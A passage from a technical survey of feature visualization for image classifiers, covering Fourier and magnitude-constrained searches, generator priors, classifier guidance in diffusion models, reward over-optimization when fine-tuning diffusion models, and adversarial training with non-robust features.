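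Yosinski and colleagues tentatively explain why pixel gradients might need this correction. In the first layer of a network they studied, the five edge filters with the lowest frequencies had an average activity of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five with the highest. The high-frequency filters may need stronger connections to the next layer in order to influence it too. Backpropagation multiplies by those same connections, so the gradient would overemphasize fine detail.

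Olah and colleagues were unsure whether the Fourier basis only speeds up the search or also acts as a regularizer. The search kept improving as they greatly increased the number of steps, which suggests that it had not yet reached a peak. But when they switched off every other constraint, the Fourier basis still reduced high-frequency patterns. Both observations are consistent with the basis changing the path the search takes, which affects the resulting image because nobody runs the search to the end.

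*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) describes the scaling factor as a penalty on high frequencies. Scaling alone is not a penalty, but the method also penalizes the squared Fourier coefficients. If that penalty applies before scaling, a fine wave needs a larger coefficient than a coarse one to be equally visible, so it is penalized more, and this moves the optimum.

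A search may thus stop somewhere other than the maximum. Penalties, random transformations and hard limits can move the maximum itself, because they change the objective or the set of allowed images, while a new basis can only change where the search stops. So neither a noisy image from a pixel search nor a clean one from a Fourier search proves what the unit's highest peak looks like. If the Fourier image is clean only because of the path the search took, a longer or better search could produce a noisy one.

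### Fixing the magnitudes

The Fourier method failed to produce readable images on large modern networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the images it produced from a vision transformer had far more high-frequency energy than photographs do. Adding more random transformations did not solve the problem.

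Their method, MACO, fixes the magnitude of every wave at its average over a large set of photographs, r, and lets the search change only the phases φ:

φ* = argmax_φ E_τ[ f(τ(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))) ]

The method optimizes only the phases of the waves that make up an image, because people recognize objects mainly by phase, not magnitude. Fixing the magnitudes halves the number of values to search over and removes the need to tune a penalty weight λ. The method keeps only two random transformations, added noise and cropping.

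Fel and colleagues made 500 pictures for each of three networks and compared MACO with the Fourier method. MACO's pictures were between 19% and 40% closer to real photographs of the intended class, as measured by the networks' internal activity. On FID, a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ, the improvement was only 2% to 8%. Six other classifiers recognized the intended class in 82% to 97% of the pictures made from a ResNet with MACO, compared with 20% to 64% of those made with the Fourier method.

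They then removed parts of each method on one network, FlexiViT. Lower numbers in the first two columns mean more natural images.

| Constraints | Distance from real images | FID | Class logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed magnitudes, noise and cropping | 618 | 208 | 5.05 |
| Fixed magnitudes and noise | 680 | 299 | 8.18 |
| Fixed magnitudes only | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier basis with random transformations | 673 | 259 | 3.22 |
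| Fourier basis only | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

Fixing the magnitudes does little on its own. Compared with the bare Fourier basis, it gives a slightly smaller distance, a slightly worse FID and nearly the same logit. Adding noise and cropping produces most of the improvement but cuts the logit by more than half. Without the constraints, the search in this experiment found less natural images that excited the unit more.

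*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses MACO as a tool and describes it as keeping images within the natural image distribution. That description is too strong, because an image with exactly the average magnitudes but random phases looks like cloudy noise. The constraint can also exclude too much. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may need an unnatural spectrum to show what a unit responds to, including features it should not rely on.

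### Matching real images instead of maximizing

The best-supported recent successor, *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), imitates the network's response to real images instead of maximizing a unit. It starts with a set of reference images, which are random photographs of a class or, for a unit inside the network, the image patches that excite it most. It then searches for a new image that produces a similar spread of activity in the network's channels.

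VITAL compares two images by listing a channel's activity at every position in each, sorting both lists and penalizing the squared difference between values of the same rank. If a channel detects eyes, a photograph of a dog might activate it strongly in two places. An image covered in eyes might activate it in fifty, so most of its high values would be paired with low ones and the penalty would be large. Maximization can instead favor the image covered in eyes, because each extra eye can raise the score. For units inside the network, VITAL also weights activity by its estimated relevance to the unit. This stops it from drawing grass for a unit that detects ears just because the animals in the reference images stand on grass.

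In tests on ResNet50, the network assigned 99.9% of VITAL's class pictures to the intended class, compared with 29.4% of MACO's. CLIP, which was not used to make the pictures, chose the right class for 66.6% of VITAL's, 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. Görgün and colleagues found similarly large gaps between VITAL and MACO on four other networks, and people also preferred VITAL's pictures. DeepInversion, an older method that also uses statistics from real images, had a better FID than VITAL on two of the networks, but it can't make pictures of units inside a network.

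MACO's poor result here is hard to reconcile with the 82% to 97% reported in its own paper for other classifiers. The two papers used different networks and image sizes, and each method did best in its own paper's tests. VITAL's lead is large enough to take seriously, but its exact size probably depends a lot on the setup.

VITAL also has a different goal from activation maximization. It finds an image typical of those that excite a unit, and the unit's response to that image may be far below its maximum. VITAL's success is therefore not evidence that the image that produces the maximum is recognizable.

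### Did researchers tune the pictures until they liked them?

Nearly all of this work is open to the objection that people chose the settings because they produced recognizable pictures. Yosinski and colleagues, for example, tried 300 random combinations of settings, looked at the pictures and kept four combinations that gave different styles of recognizable image. This is a sensible way to build a tool, but it means the recognizability is partly a result of their choices and can't all count as a discovery about the network.

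Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the objection a mathematical form. Maximizing f(x) − λR(x) is the same as finding the most probable image under

p(x) ∝ exp(f(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

The second factor is a model of what images look like, even if the researcher thinks of R only as a way to remove noise. The picture therefore depends on both what activates the unit and what the researcher expects images to look like. An overly smooth picture, for example, may reflect the total-variation penalty more than the unit. Their own method replaces R with a generative model.

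However, the researcher's constraints account for only part of what appears in these images. A blur contains no information about gorillas, so if the same settings produce a gorilla for one output and a beetle for another, the difference must come from the network. Yosinski and colleagues also point to beetles with coherent structure across more than 100 pixels, which a rule about neighbouring pixels could not produce. They take this as a sign that the network had learned more of the whole object than earlier pictures suggested.

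Tuning by eye is more likely to mislead by leaving things out. Suppose a unit responds both to fur and to a fine texture that means nothing to people. Settings chosen for recognizability will show the fur and suppress the texture, making the unit look more human-like than it is. VITAL's reference photographs also contain information about the class, so a gorilla in its picture for "gorilla" may come partly from those photographs. MACO avoids this problem by averaging its magnitudes over photographs of all kinds.

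Researchers can answer part of the objection by using a picture to predict how the unit will respond to new inputs. In an example from Olah and colleagues, the ordinary picture for one unit suggested the top of a dog's head, with eyes and downward-curving edges. They then optimized several pictures at once and rewarded them for being different from one another. Some of these had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly responded to fur texture. The dataset examples broadly supported this, and they included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur, which no one would have predicted from a dog-head detector.

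Yosinski and colleagues describe a channel whose nine most strongly activating training images were all dog faces. The channel also responded to flowers on a blanket in front of their webcam. This response was partly visible in the optimized images but could not be guessed from the top nine photographs.

These cases are persuasive, but researchers picked them by hand and did not report how often such predictions fail. Fel and colleagues ran a more systematic test, in which people who had seen MACO's pictures predicted what a network responds to better than people who had seen the older Fourier pictures. Even if every prediction in such tests were correct, the tests would cover only inputs close to real photographs. The spoon is good evidence that the unit tracks fur-like texture in that range, but it doesn't show whether the highest-scoring inputs overall contain any fur.

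## Using a learned model of natural images

Rules about neighbouring pixels can't distinguish a whole pepper from scattered pieces of one. In 2016, researchers began replacing such rules with a second neural network that had learned from photographs what images look like. The pictures became much more realistic, but it became harder to tell which parts of a picture the unit was responsible for. Optimizing strongly enough for a high score can still override the learned model.

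### Searching the codes of an image generator

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, its code, into an image. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, searched for the code whose image most excites a unit:

y* = argmax_y [ f(G(y)) − λ‖y‖ ]

Here G is the generator, y is the code and f is the unit's activity. The loop is the same as for pixels, except that backpropagation continues through the generator to the code, and the search changes the code instead of the pixels. The penalty was slight (λ = 0.005). The search also kept every number in the code between zero and a limit based on the codes of real photographs, which improved the pictures substantially.

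Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained the generator to reconstruct photographs from the output of a later layer of CaffeNet, a classifier closely related to AlexNet. That layer represents each photograph as 4,096 numbers. They trained the generator to match the original's pixels, to match the features CaffeNet computes from those pixels, and to produce images that another network couldn't distinguish from real ones.

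The search adjusts far fewer numbers than the 154,587 values in a 227 × 227 colour image, and each number can change the whole picture at once. Codes from CaffeNet's convolutional layers produced repeated fragments, while codes from its later, fully connected layers produced coherent objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is because each number in a convolutional code describes only a small region, so the search has to adjust every region separately, with no information about whether the whole image should contain one robin or four.

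Nguyen and colleagues judged their pictures more realistic than those from any earlier method. They had tried random combinations of settings and kept the ones that gave the best pictures, so the objection about tuning by eye applies here too. They also found no correlation between how strongly a unit responded and how recognizable its picture was, so a clearer picture isn't evidence that the search got closer to the unit's maximum.

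The pictures also lacked variety. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, the search kept producing a close-up of a single plant against a green background. The nine real photographs that activate the unit most strongly look much the same, but photographs of cardoons in general vary more.

### Adding a step towards likely images

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed the lack of variety by treating the search as a way of drawing samples. They wanted images that are likely in general, with probability p(x), and that the classifier also assigns to a chosen class c, with probability p(c|x). Multiplying the two gives the target, and the search follows this rule:

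x_{t+1} = x_t + ε₁ ∂log p(x_t)/∂x_t + ε₂ ∂log p(c|x_t)/∂x_t + N(0, ε₃²)

The ε₁ term moves the image towards a more likely image of any class. The ε₂ term moves it towards one that the classifier assigns to class c with more confidence. This is ordinary activation maximization with the log of the class probability as its target. The last term adds random noise with standard deviation ε₃, so that the search keeps finding different images.

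The first term seems to require a formula for p(x), which nobody has, but the rule needs only its gradient. A denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to remove noise from images, can supply an estimate. If R(x) is the cleaned-up version of x and the training noise had variance σ², then

∂log p(x)/∂x ≈ (R(x) − x) / σ²

A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance 0.01. The best denoiser divides its input by 1.01, so it turns 2 into about 1.98. The formula gives (1.98 − 2)/0.01 ≈ −2, and the true gradient of the log density at 2 is exactly −2. The denoiser moves an input towards values that are more common in the data.

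Earlier methods are special cases of this rule. Setting ε₁ and ε₃ to zero gives the unrestrained search, which produces fooling images. A squared penalty on pixel values corresponds to a very crude model of photographs, a p(x) in which every pixel independently follows a normal distribution around its average.

Applying the rule directly to pixels worked poorly, so Nguyen and colleagues applied it to a generator's codes. Their best version turns a code into an image, uses CaffeNet to compute a new code from that image, and takes the difference between the two codes as the step towards likely images, so it needs no separate denoiser. The images were more varied and of better quality than before. Increasing ε₁ made them more generic and less typical of the class. The best results came with almost no noise (ε₃ = 10⁻¹⁷), although noise was supposed to provide the variety.

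The learned prior did not always prevent fooling images. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced the classifier with a network that writes captions, the search often found reasonable pictures for a caption. It also found some that people could not recognize, even though the network gave the caption a high score for them. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the captioning network is easy to fool, but they also mention other possible causes.

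### The reweighted prior

All these methods trade a high score against staying close to a prior. To state the trade-off exactly, suppose we choose a whole distribution of images, q, instead of a single image. We want the average score s(x) to be high, but we pay a cost for moving away from the prior p:

maximize E_q[s(x)] − β KL(q‖p), where KL(q‖p) = Σ_x q(x) log( q(x)/p(x) )

The KL divergence is zero when q equals p, and it grows as q puts more weight on images that p considers unlikely. The number β sets the price of moving away, so a smaller β means more pressure to raise the score. The solution takes three steps:

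1. Define p*(x) = p(x) exp(s(x)/β) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.
2. Take logarithms and rearrange to get s(x) = β log( p*(x)/p(x) ) + β log Z. Substitute this for s(x) in the objective, which becomes β log Z − β KL(q‖p*).
3. The first term doesn't depend on q. The second is highest when KL(q‖p*) is zero, so the best q is p* itself.

The optimum is thus the prior with every image's probability multiplied by exp(s(x)/β). Searching for a single image under the same trade-off means finding the most probable image in this distribution, which is the one with the highest s(x) + β log p(x). Fluency penalties in text searches and KL penalties in language-model training have the same form.

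Suppose the score measures how attractive a face is. The table shows how the probability would be split among three images at different values of β.

| Image | Prior | Score | β = 1 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.8 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary face | 10⁻² | 5 | 83% | 76% | 1.4% | ≈ 0% |
| Striking face | 10⁻⁴ | 8 | 17% | 21% | 0.6% | ≈ 0% |
| Noise pattern | 10⁻³⁰ | 60 | 0.006% | 2.6% | 98% | ≈ 100% |

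At β = 1, the ordinary face has a weight of 10⁻² × e⁵ ≈ 1.48, the striking face 10⁻⁴ × e⁸ ≈ 0.30 and the noise pattern 10⁻³⁰ × e⁶⁰ ≈ 0.0001. The prior has almost eliminated the noise pattern despite its high score. Lowering β slightly shifts some probability from the ordinary face to the striking one, as intended, but by β = 0.8 the noise pattern has nearly all the probability.

The change is abrupt because pressure multiplies differences in score but does not change the prior. The prior favors the ordinary face over the noise pattern by ln(10²⁸) ≈ 64.5, whatever β is. The score favors the noise pattern by 55/β, which exceeds 64.5 once β falls below about 0.85. Good results at one level of pressure are therefore weak evidence that results will be good at a slightly higher level, unless we know what scores the unlikely inputs can reach.

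The problem is worse in practice because real image spaces contain vast numbers of noise patterns, while the example has only one. A million patterns with the same prior and score would together have more than 98% of the probability even at β = 1. The prior is itself a trained network. It was trained on few or no images far from ordinary photographs, so its probabilities for such images may also be wrong.

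### Classifier guidance in diffusion models

Most evidence on this kind of trade-off comes from diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it over many steps until an image remains. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) used a classifier to steer these steps towards a chosen class, a method they call classifier guidance.

At each step, the diffusion model proposes a slightly cleaner image by drawing from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. To steer towards class c, the sampler should multiply the probability of each candidate by the classifier's p(c|x). It can't do this exactly, but over a small step log p(c|x) is nearly a straight line with some slope g. Multiplying a normal distribution by the exponential of a straight line only moves its mean, so the new distribution has mean μ + Σg and the same covariance. In practice,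 Dhariwal and Nichol multiplied the shift by a guidance scale, w:

new mean = μ + wΣg

Multiplying the slope of log p(c|x) by w gives the slope of log p(c|x)ʷ, so guidance approximately samples images with probability proportional to p(x) · p(c|x)ʷ. This is the reweighted prior with score s(x) = log p(c|x) and β = 1/w. The match is inexact because of the straight-line approximation and because, when w is not 1, raising the classifier's probability to the power w at every noisy step is not quite the same as doing so once for the finished image.

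Dhariwal and Nichol measured the results on 256 × 256 images with two models, one that received no class information and one that already took the class as an input. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones. Recall measures variety, as the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones. A lower FID is better.

| Model | Guidance scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
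|---|---|---|---|---|
| No class input | None | 26.21 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| No class input | 1 | 33.03 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| No class input | 10 | 12.00 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Class input | None | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Class input | 1 | 4.59 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Class input | 10 | 9.11 | 0.88 | 0.32 |

In the model with class input, stronger guidance steadily increased precision and reduced variety. A scale of 1 gave the best FID in the table, and at 10 the loss of variety outweighed the gain in precision. The model without class input needed stronger guidance. At a scale of 1, its classifier gave the intended class a probability of around 50%, but the images didn't look like that class. At 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and images for "Pembroke Welsh corgi" looked much more like corgis, so within this range stronger guidance made the classifier's score more trustworthy.

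*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) reports the same trade-off between variety and quality without using any classifier gradients. The method combines the model's own predictions with and without the class label. This result is evidence against the suspicion that guidance with a classifier merely exploits FID, which is itself computed from a classifier's features.

Dhariwal and Nichol could raise the scale tenfold without getting adversarial examples. This may be partly because their score was the log of a probability, which can't exceed zero, whereas a logit can grow without limit. If the classifier gives an ordinary image of the class a probability of 50%, the image scores −0.69, and no noise pattern can score more than 0.69 higher. If the pattern's prior probability were 10²⁸ times smaller than the image's, the scale would have to reach about 93 before the pattern became more likely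 than the image. They had also trained their classifier on noisy images, which probably helped, and their experiments don't separate the two effects.

Using a learned image model also affects the choice between logits and probabilities. Logits gave better pictures under weak regularizers, but *Feature Visualization* notes that probabilities can be a principled target when a generative model provides strong regularization. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues recommend the log of the probability because it is the term in the sampling rule. Using the log probability also limits how much an absurd input can gain.

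### Training a generator against a learned scorer

The methods so far keep the generator's weights fixed, but researchers also retrain generators to score higher. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method called DDPO and applied it to Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text prompts. The model produces images, a scorer rates them, and training makes the denoising steps behind high-scoring images more likely. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduced DRaFT, which instead sends the scorer's gradient back through the denoising steps. DRaFT raised scores from an aesthetic predictor more than 200 times faster than reinforcement learning did.

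The basic objective in both cases is only the average score, which corresponds to β = 0 in the formula. Training starts from the original model, but nothing in the objective keeps the new model close to it. DDPO limits how far the model can move in each update, but not how far it can move over many updates.

| Scorer | What training did to the images |
|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor trained on human ratings | Turned natural-looking images into artistic drawings (Black and colleagues); eventually made them nearly identical (Clark and colleagues) |
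| HPSv2, trained on people's choices between images | Made them more colourful and less photorealistic (Clark and colleagues) |
| Match between the prompt and a description by LLaVA, a vision-language model | Made them more faithful to the prompt, but cartoon-like (Black and colleagues) |
| An image classifier's "cat" output | Gave bears, dogs and mice cat-like textures (Clark and colleagues) |

The aesthetic predictor was trained on 176,000 human ratings, and the highest-rated images were mostly artwork, which is a likely reason the model learned to turn photographs into drawings. The predictor also rates one image at a time, so it does not penalize the model for collapsing into near-identical high-scoring images.

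The cause of the cartoon style is less clear. Black and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily, which would be a flaw in the scorer. But the prompts described animals riding bikes, playing chess and washing dishes, and such scenes probably appear in the original training data more often as cartoons than as photographs.

Clark and colleagues' cat experiment shows most clearly how a good prior changes the errors that optimization finds. To find adversarial examples, they gave the generator prompts such as "mouse" and rewarded it when a ResNet-50 classifier labeled the image "cat". The resulting animals mostly kept their shapes but had cat-like textures. These errors look more natural than static, and they show that this classifier relies heavily on texture.

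Training against these scorers also brought real improvements. The model followed the prompt "a raccoon washing dishes" less than half the time before one of Clark and colleagues' longer runs, and almost always afterwards. They also trained a model on PickScore, another predictor of human preferences, and found that the gains carried over fairly well to HPSv2. If training had only exploited quirks of PickScore, scores from the separately trained HPSv2 should not have risen. But the two scorers could share some flaws, since both were trained on people's choices between generated images.

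A model that starts out producing realistic images can still learn to produce noise if noise scores well. When Black and colleagues rewarded images for having large file sizes, the model added high-frequency noise and sharp edges. The scorer worked as intended, since large files were the goal. Black and colleagues left for future work the problem of over-optimization, in which the model drifts too far from the original to be useful.

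Clark and colleagues compared several ways to limit the damage. DRaFT keeps the original weights W₀ fixed and trains a small correction BA, so a layer computes W₀x + BAx. Multiplying the correction by a number below 1 after training moves the model partway back to the original. They found this worked better than a KL penalty or stopping early. All three methods keep the model closer to the original, but none corrects the scorer.

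The problem remained in 2026, when *HPSv3++* pointed out that the usual training methods keep the scorer frozen while the generator changes. As the generator improves, its images become less like those the scorer learned from, and the scores become less reliable. This is extremal Goodhart, even though the images may still look natural. Some researchers have changed the training algorithm. *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models* (2024) presents methods meant to reduce over-optimization, and *HPSv3++* describes one that holds the generator close to a fixed dataset. *HPSv3++* itself argues for scorers that can adapt as the generator changes.

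### How much comes from the unit and how much from the prior

Suppose a search for an image that activates the "lawn mower" unit produces a realistic lawn mower on grass. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the grass makes it more likely that the unit has learned to respond to grass. A learned prior weakens this argument. If 80% of the lawn mowers in the prior stand on grass and the unit doesn't respond to grass, the weight exp(s(x)/β) is the same with or without grass, so 80% of the lawn mowers drawn from the reweighted prior will still stand on grass.

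Nguyen and colleagues tested how strongly their generator shaped the pictures it made. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 classes of normal photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They altered the photographs by shuffling their quarters for the first classifier, swapping their colour channels for the second and blurring them for the third. They then used the same generator, trained only on normal photographs, to make pictures for both kinds of class. The pictures for altered classes had jumbled objects, swapped colours or blurred details, while those for normal classes often looked normal. The generator therefore doesn't force every picture to look like a normal photograph, and some of the large-scale structure comes from the classifier unit being maximized.

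They also investigated why some units produced patches of texture instead of whole objects. They took five such classes, including "school bus" and "tabby cat", and moved the photographs with a standard view of the object into new classes. After retraining, the pictures for the new classes showed complete buses and standing cats. Only 2% of the photographs in the original "school bus" class had shown such a view, compared with 31% for "table lamp", whose unit had produced whole lamps from the start. The earlier pictures lacked whole objects mostly because of what the units had learned, since the generator could produce whole objects for the new classes.

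A generated image can also be informative because it lacks something we would expect. Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced branches and trees with no birds. The researchers then edited the bird out of a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. The prior can't explain the missing birds, since birds on branches are normal in photographs. The captioning network had learned to treat the branch as sufficient evidence of a bird.

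Other features of the pictures depend on the generator. Nguyen and colleagues found that it drew human and animal faces badly, so a poor picture of a face is weak evidence about a face-detecting unit. Picture quality also fell for GoogLeNet and ResNet, which are more accurate classifiers than CaffeNet but whose designs differ more from it. They could not tell whether this was because the generator suited CaffeNet best or because gradients pass less easily through deeper networks. Either way, differences between two networks' pictures may partly reflect how well the method fits each network.

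The jumbled, recoloured and blurred photographs used in the tests are unusual, but people can still recognize what is in them. They don't contain the fine patterns that dominate an unrestrained search and matter most for fooling images, so the tests also don't show whether the generator could draw such a pattern for a unit that responds to it.

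## Retraining the classifier instead of constraining the search

Blurs, random shifts and image generators steer the search away from a classifier's errors but leave the errors in place. The alternative is to train the errors out of the classifier. Retraining on batches of fooling images gave uneven protection, but after adversarial training, a more thorough version of the idea, plain gradient ascent on the pixels produces recognizable objects.

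### Training on the worst nearby image

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss L, a measure of error, over images x with labels y. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest loss on the worst image near each x:

min_θ E_{(x,y)} [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here δ is a change to the image and ε is the limit on its size. Researchers measure the size either as the overall length of the change (the ℓ2 norm) or as the largest change to any one value (the ℓ∞ norm). Training alternates between the two halves of the formula:

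1. Take a batch of labelled photographs.
2. For each one, climb the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Whenever the change exceeds the limit, pull it back to the nearest allowed one. This search is called projected gradient descent.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images, keeping the original labels.
4. Repeat with new photographs and a new search against the updated weights.

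*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) used seven search steps per image and an ℓ2 limit of 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, shifts each value by about two of the 256 brightness levels.

A linear classifier, where many tiny changes to the pixels add up, shows why adversarial training helps. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) conclude that if an adversary can move every pixel by ε, a pixel is worth using only if its correlation with the label is above roughly ε. Ordinary training gives some weight to pixels with much weaker correlations, and adversarial training removes those weights. When they adversarially trained a linear classifier to tell 5s from 7s, it gave no weight to pixels whose correlation with the label was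 below a threshold.

### What plain gradient ascent finds

Tsipras and colleagues adversarially trained a network, usually called a robust classifier, on a simplified ImageNet with a few broad classes such as "dog" and "insect". Training limited changes to each image to an ℓ2 distance of 1. They then followed the gradient from test images, allowing changes of up to 40. With an ordinary network, the results looked like noisy copies of the original photographs, while with the robust classifier they often looked like members of another class.

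Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, used activation maximization on single units in the last layer before the outputs, with no regularizer, starting from photographs or noise. In a robust ResNet-50, a given unit produced the same recognizable concept from different starting points, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the search raised the unit's activity just as easily, but the image usually resembled its starting point or contained patterns that meant nothing to people.

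They also altered one photograph until its last-layer activity matched that of a second photograph. With the ordinary network, the altered photograph's activity could match the second's almost exactly while the photograph still looked like the first. With the robust network, the altered photograph came to look like the second, even for classes the network had never seen. Matching the robust network's activity closely also required allowing far larger changes than those used in training. Training on small changes to each photograph had therefore also affected how the network responded to much larger ones.

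*Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used the same loop to generate images of a chosen class, fill in missing regions, turn horses into zebras, sharpen small pictures and turn sketches into realistic animals. The generated ImageNet pictures had mixed scores against BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time. They did better on Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the images confidently, scoring 259 to BigGAN's 233. They did much worse on FID, where lower is better, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which transfer between classifiers, so a score based on a classifier's confidence overstates their quality.

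The starting points also helped. For generation, Santurkar and colleagues drew each starting image from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the class, so it already had the class's typical colours and layout. The images that Engstrom and colleagues produced from noise are better evidence that the network supplies the content.

Engstrom and colleagues argue that dropping the regularizer removes the doubt about whether a picture reflects the network or the researcher's taste. This is true of the search, but they also describe robust training as a way to impose a human prior on what the network learns. The choice of permitted changes encodes the fact that people ignore small pixel differences. The pictures are faithful to the robust network, but they don't show what the ordinary network, whose pictures looked like noise, had learned.

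Researchers disagree about why robust training has this effect. *MAGIC* (2022) cites one account in which the classifier learns more high-level features and another in which its gradients stay closer to the set of natural images.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people can't see

What had the ordinary network learned, then? Ilyas and colleagues start from a definition. For two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature f, meaning here any function of the image, is useful if it correlates with the label on average:

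E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

E[ min_{δ permitted} y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature helps predict an image's label, but stops being reliable when the image is changed slightly to fool the classifier. Ordinary training doesn't favor robust features over non-robust ones, since both lower the loss.

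To show that real datasets contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks completely mislabelled. They chose a target class for each photograph, made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network would assign the photograph to that class, and labelled it accordingly. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now have the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

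| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on the simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the strongest evidence. In that training set, every visible dog has the label of the class after "dog", so a network that relied on what people see would learn to mislabel real photographs. The new network got 43.7% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would get about 10%, so it must have learned from the faint changes, and what it learned also applied to real photographs. When a robust network guided the changes instead, accuracy fell to 5.8%, and the new network mostly predicted the shifted labels.

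The reverse experiment also worked, though less completely. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt each CIFAR-10 image to keep only what a robust network responds to, then trained a new network on these images with ordinary training. It classified 85.4% of normal test images correctly, and 48.2% when an attacker could change each image by up to 0.25. An ordinary network trained on the original images scored 95.3% and 4.5%. Much of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data, not just the training method.

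Ilyas and colleagues got the same results for the rebuilt images when the new network had a different design, which suggests that the altered images don't simply encode the first network's weights. Visible features could leak into the set with random targets, and a follow-up by Gabriel Goh found a small effect of this kind. Such leakage can't explain the last row, where the visible features point to the wrong answer.

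So the classifier had learned something real about the photographs that was not the human concept. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) agrees, and rules out overfitting to quirks of one training set as the full explanation. This supports the suspicion that some of the noise in an unrestrained search is evidence for the class. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a regularizer chosen to make pictures readable hides this evidence, even though the network relies on it.

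"Useful" here, however, means useful on average over a dataset, which implies nothing about inputs far outside it. In Goodhart's terms, a faint texture can be a good proxy for "dog" among photographs but become unreliable once someone can add it to a picture of a cat.

Useful features also don't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed some, and that a new network trained on them learns nothing that generalizes. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3 in a high-dimensional space. It made no errors on 10 million random points, but its decision boundary had the wrong shape and cut through the spheres in places that random sampling almost never reached. No feature of the points there predicted the wrong class. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They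 Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to the way networks pack many features into fewer dimensions.

### Several resolutions at once

Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried to make a classifier robust without adversarial training in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024). The classifier receives a stack of copies of each image, which are shrunk to different resolutions and then enlarged again, with noise added before and after the enlarging. A fine pattern that fools the classifier at full resolution mostly disappears from the lower-resolution copies, so an attack has to work at every scale. The classifier also combines predictions from several of its layers, because an attack that makes the final layer classify a dog as a car can leave dog-like activity in earlier layers.

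Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their classifier was at least as robust as the best of the time and needed a small fraction of the computation. Attacks on it also produced changes that people could interpret. But *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) concluded that the defense's randomness and its way of combining layers had hidden useful gradients from standard attacks, and that attacks adapted to the defense defeat it. Readable images therefore don't prove that a classifier is robust.

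Fort and Whitaker's *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) moves the idea from the classifier into the search. It reports natural-looking images from the caption-matching model CLIP, with no image generator and no retraining. The search adjusts a set of images P_r of different resolutions r, from a single pixel up to full size, and adds them together:

x = Σ_r enlarge(P_r)

If one coarse pixel covers a 16 × 16 block of fine pixels, its gradient is the sum of their 256 gradients. When each of those is 0.01, the coarse pixel's gradient is 2.56, and one step changes the whole block 256 times as much as the finest layer alone would. When half are 0.01 and half are −0.01, the sum is zero and only the finest layer changes. Broad, coherent changes therefore grow much faster than pixel-level noise.

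The content of Fort and Whitaker's pictures has to come from the network, because a sum of resolutions contains no information about what a caption means. But the absence of noise is largely due to the parameterization. Like the Fourier basis, it changes the route of the search but not the highest-scoring image, since the finest layer can produce any image by itself. It doesn't remove the unrecognizable images that CLIP scores highly. The pictures show that an ordinary network contains enough information to draw good images, but not that it scores them above every other input. With a robust classifier, an unmodified pixel search is enough, so more of the result is due to the network.

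### What robustness costs and how far it reaches

Tsipras and colleagues measured the price in accuracy by training CIFAR-10 networks with different ℓ∞ limits and attacking each within its own limit.

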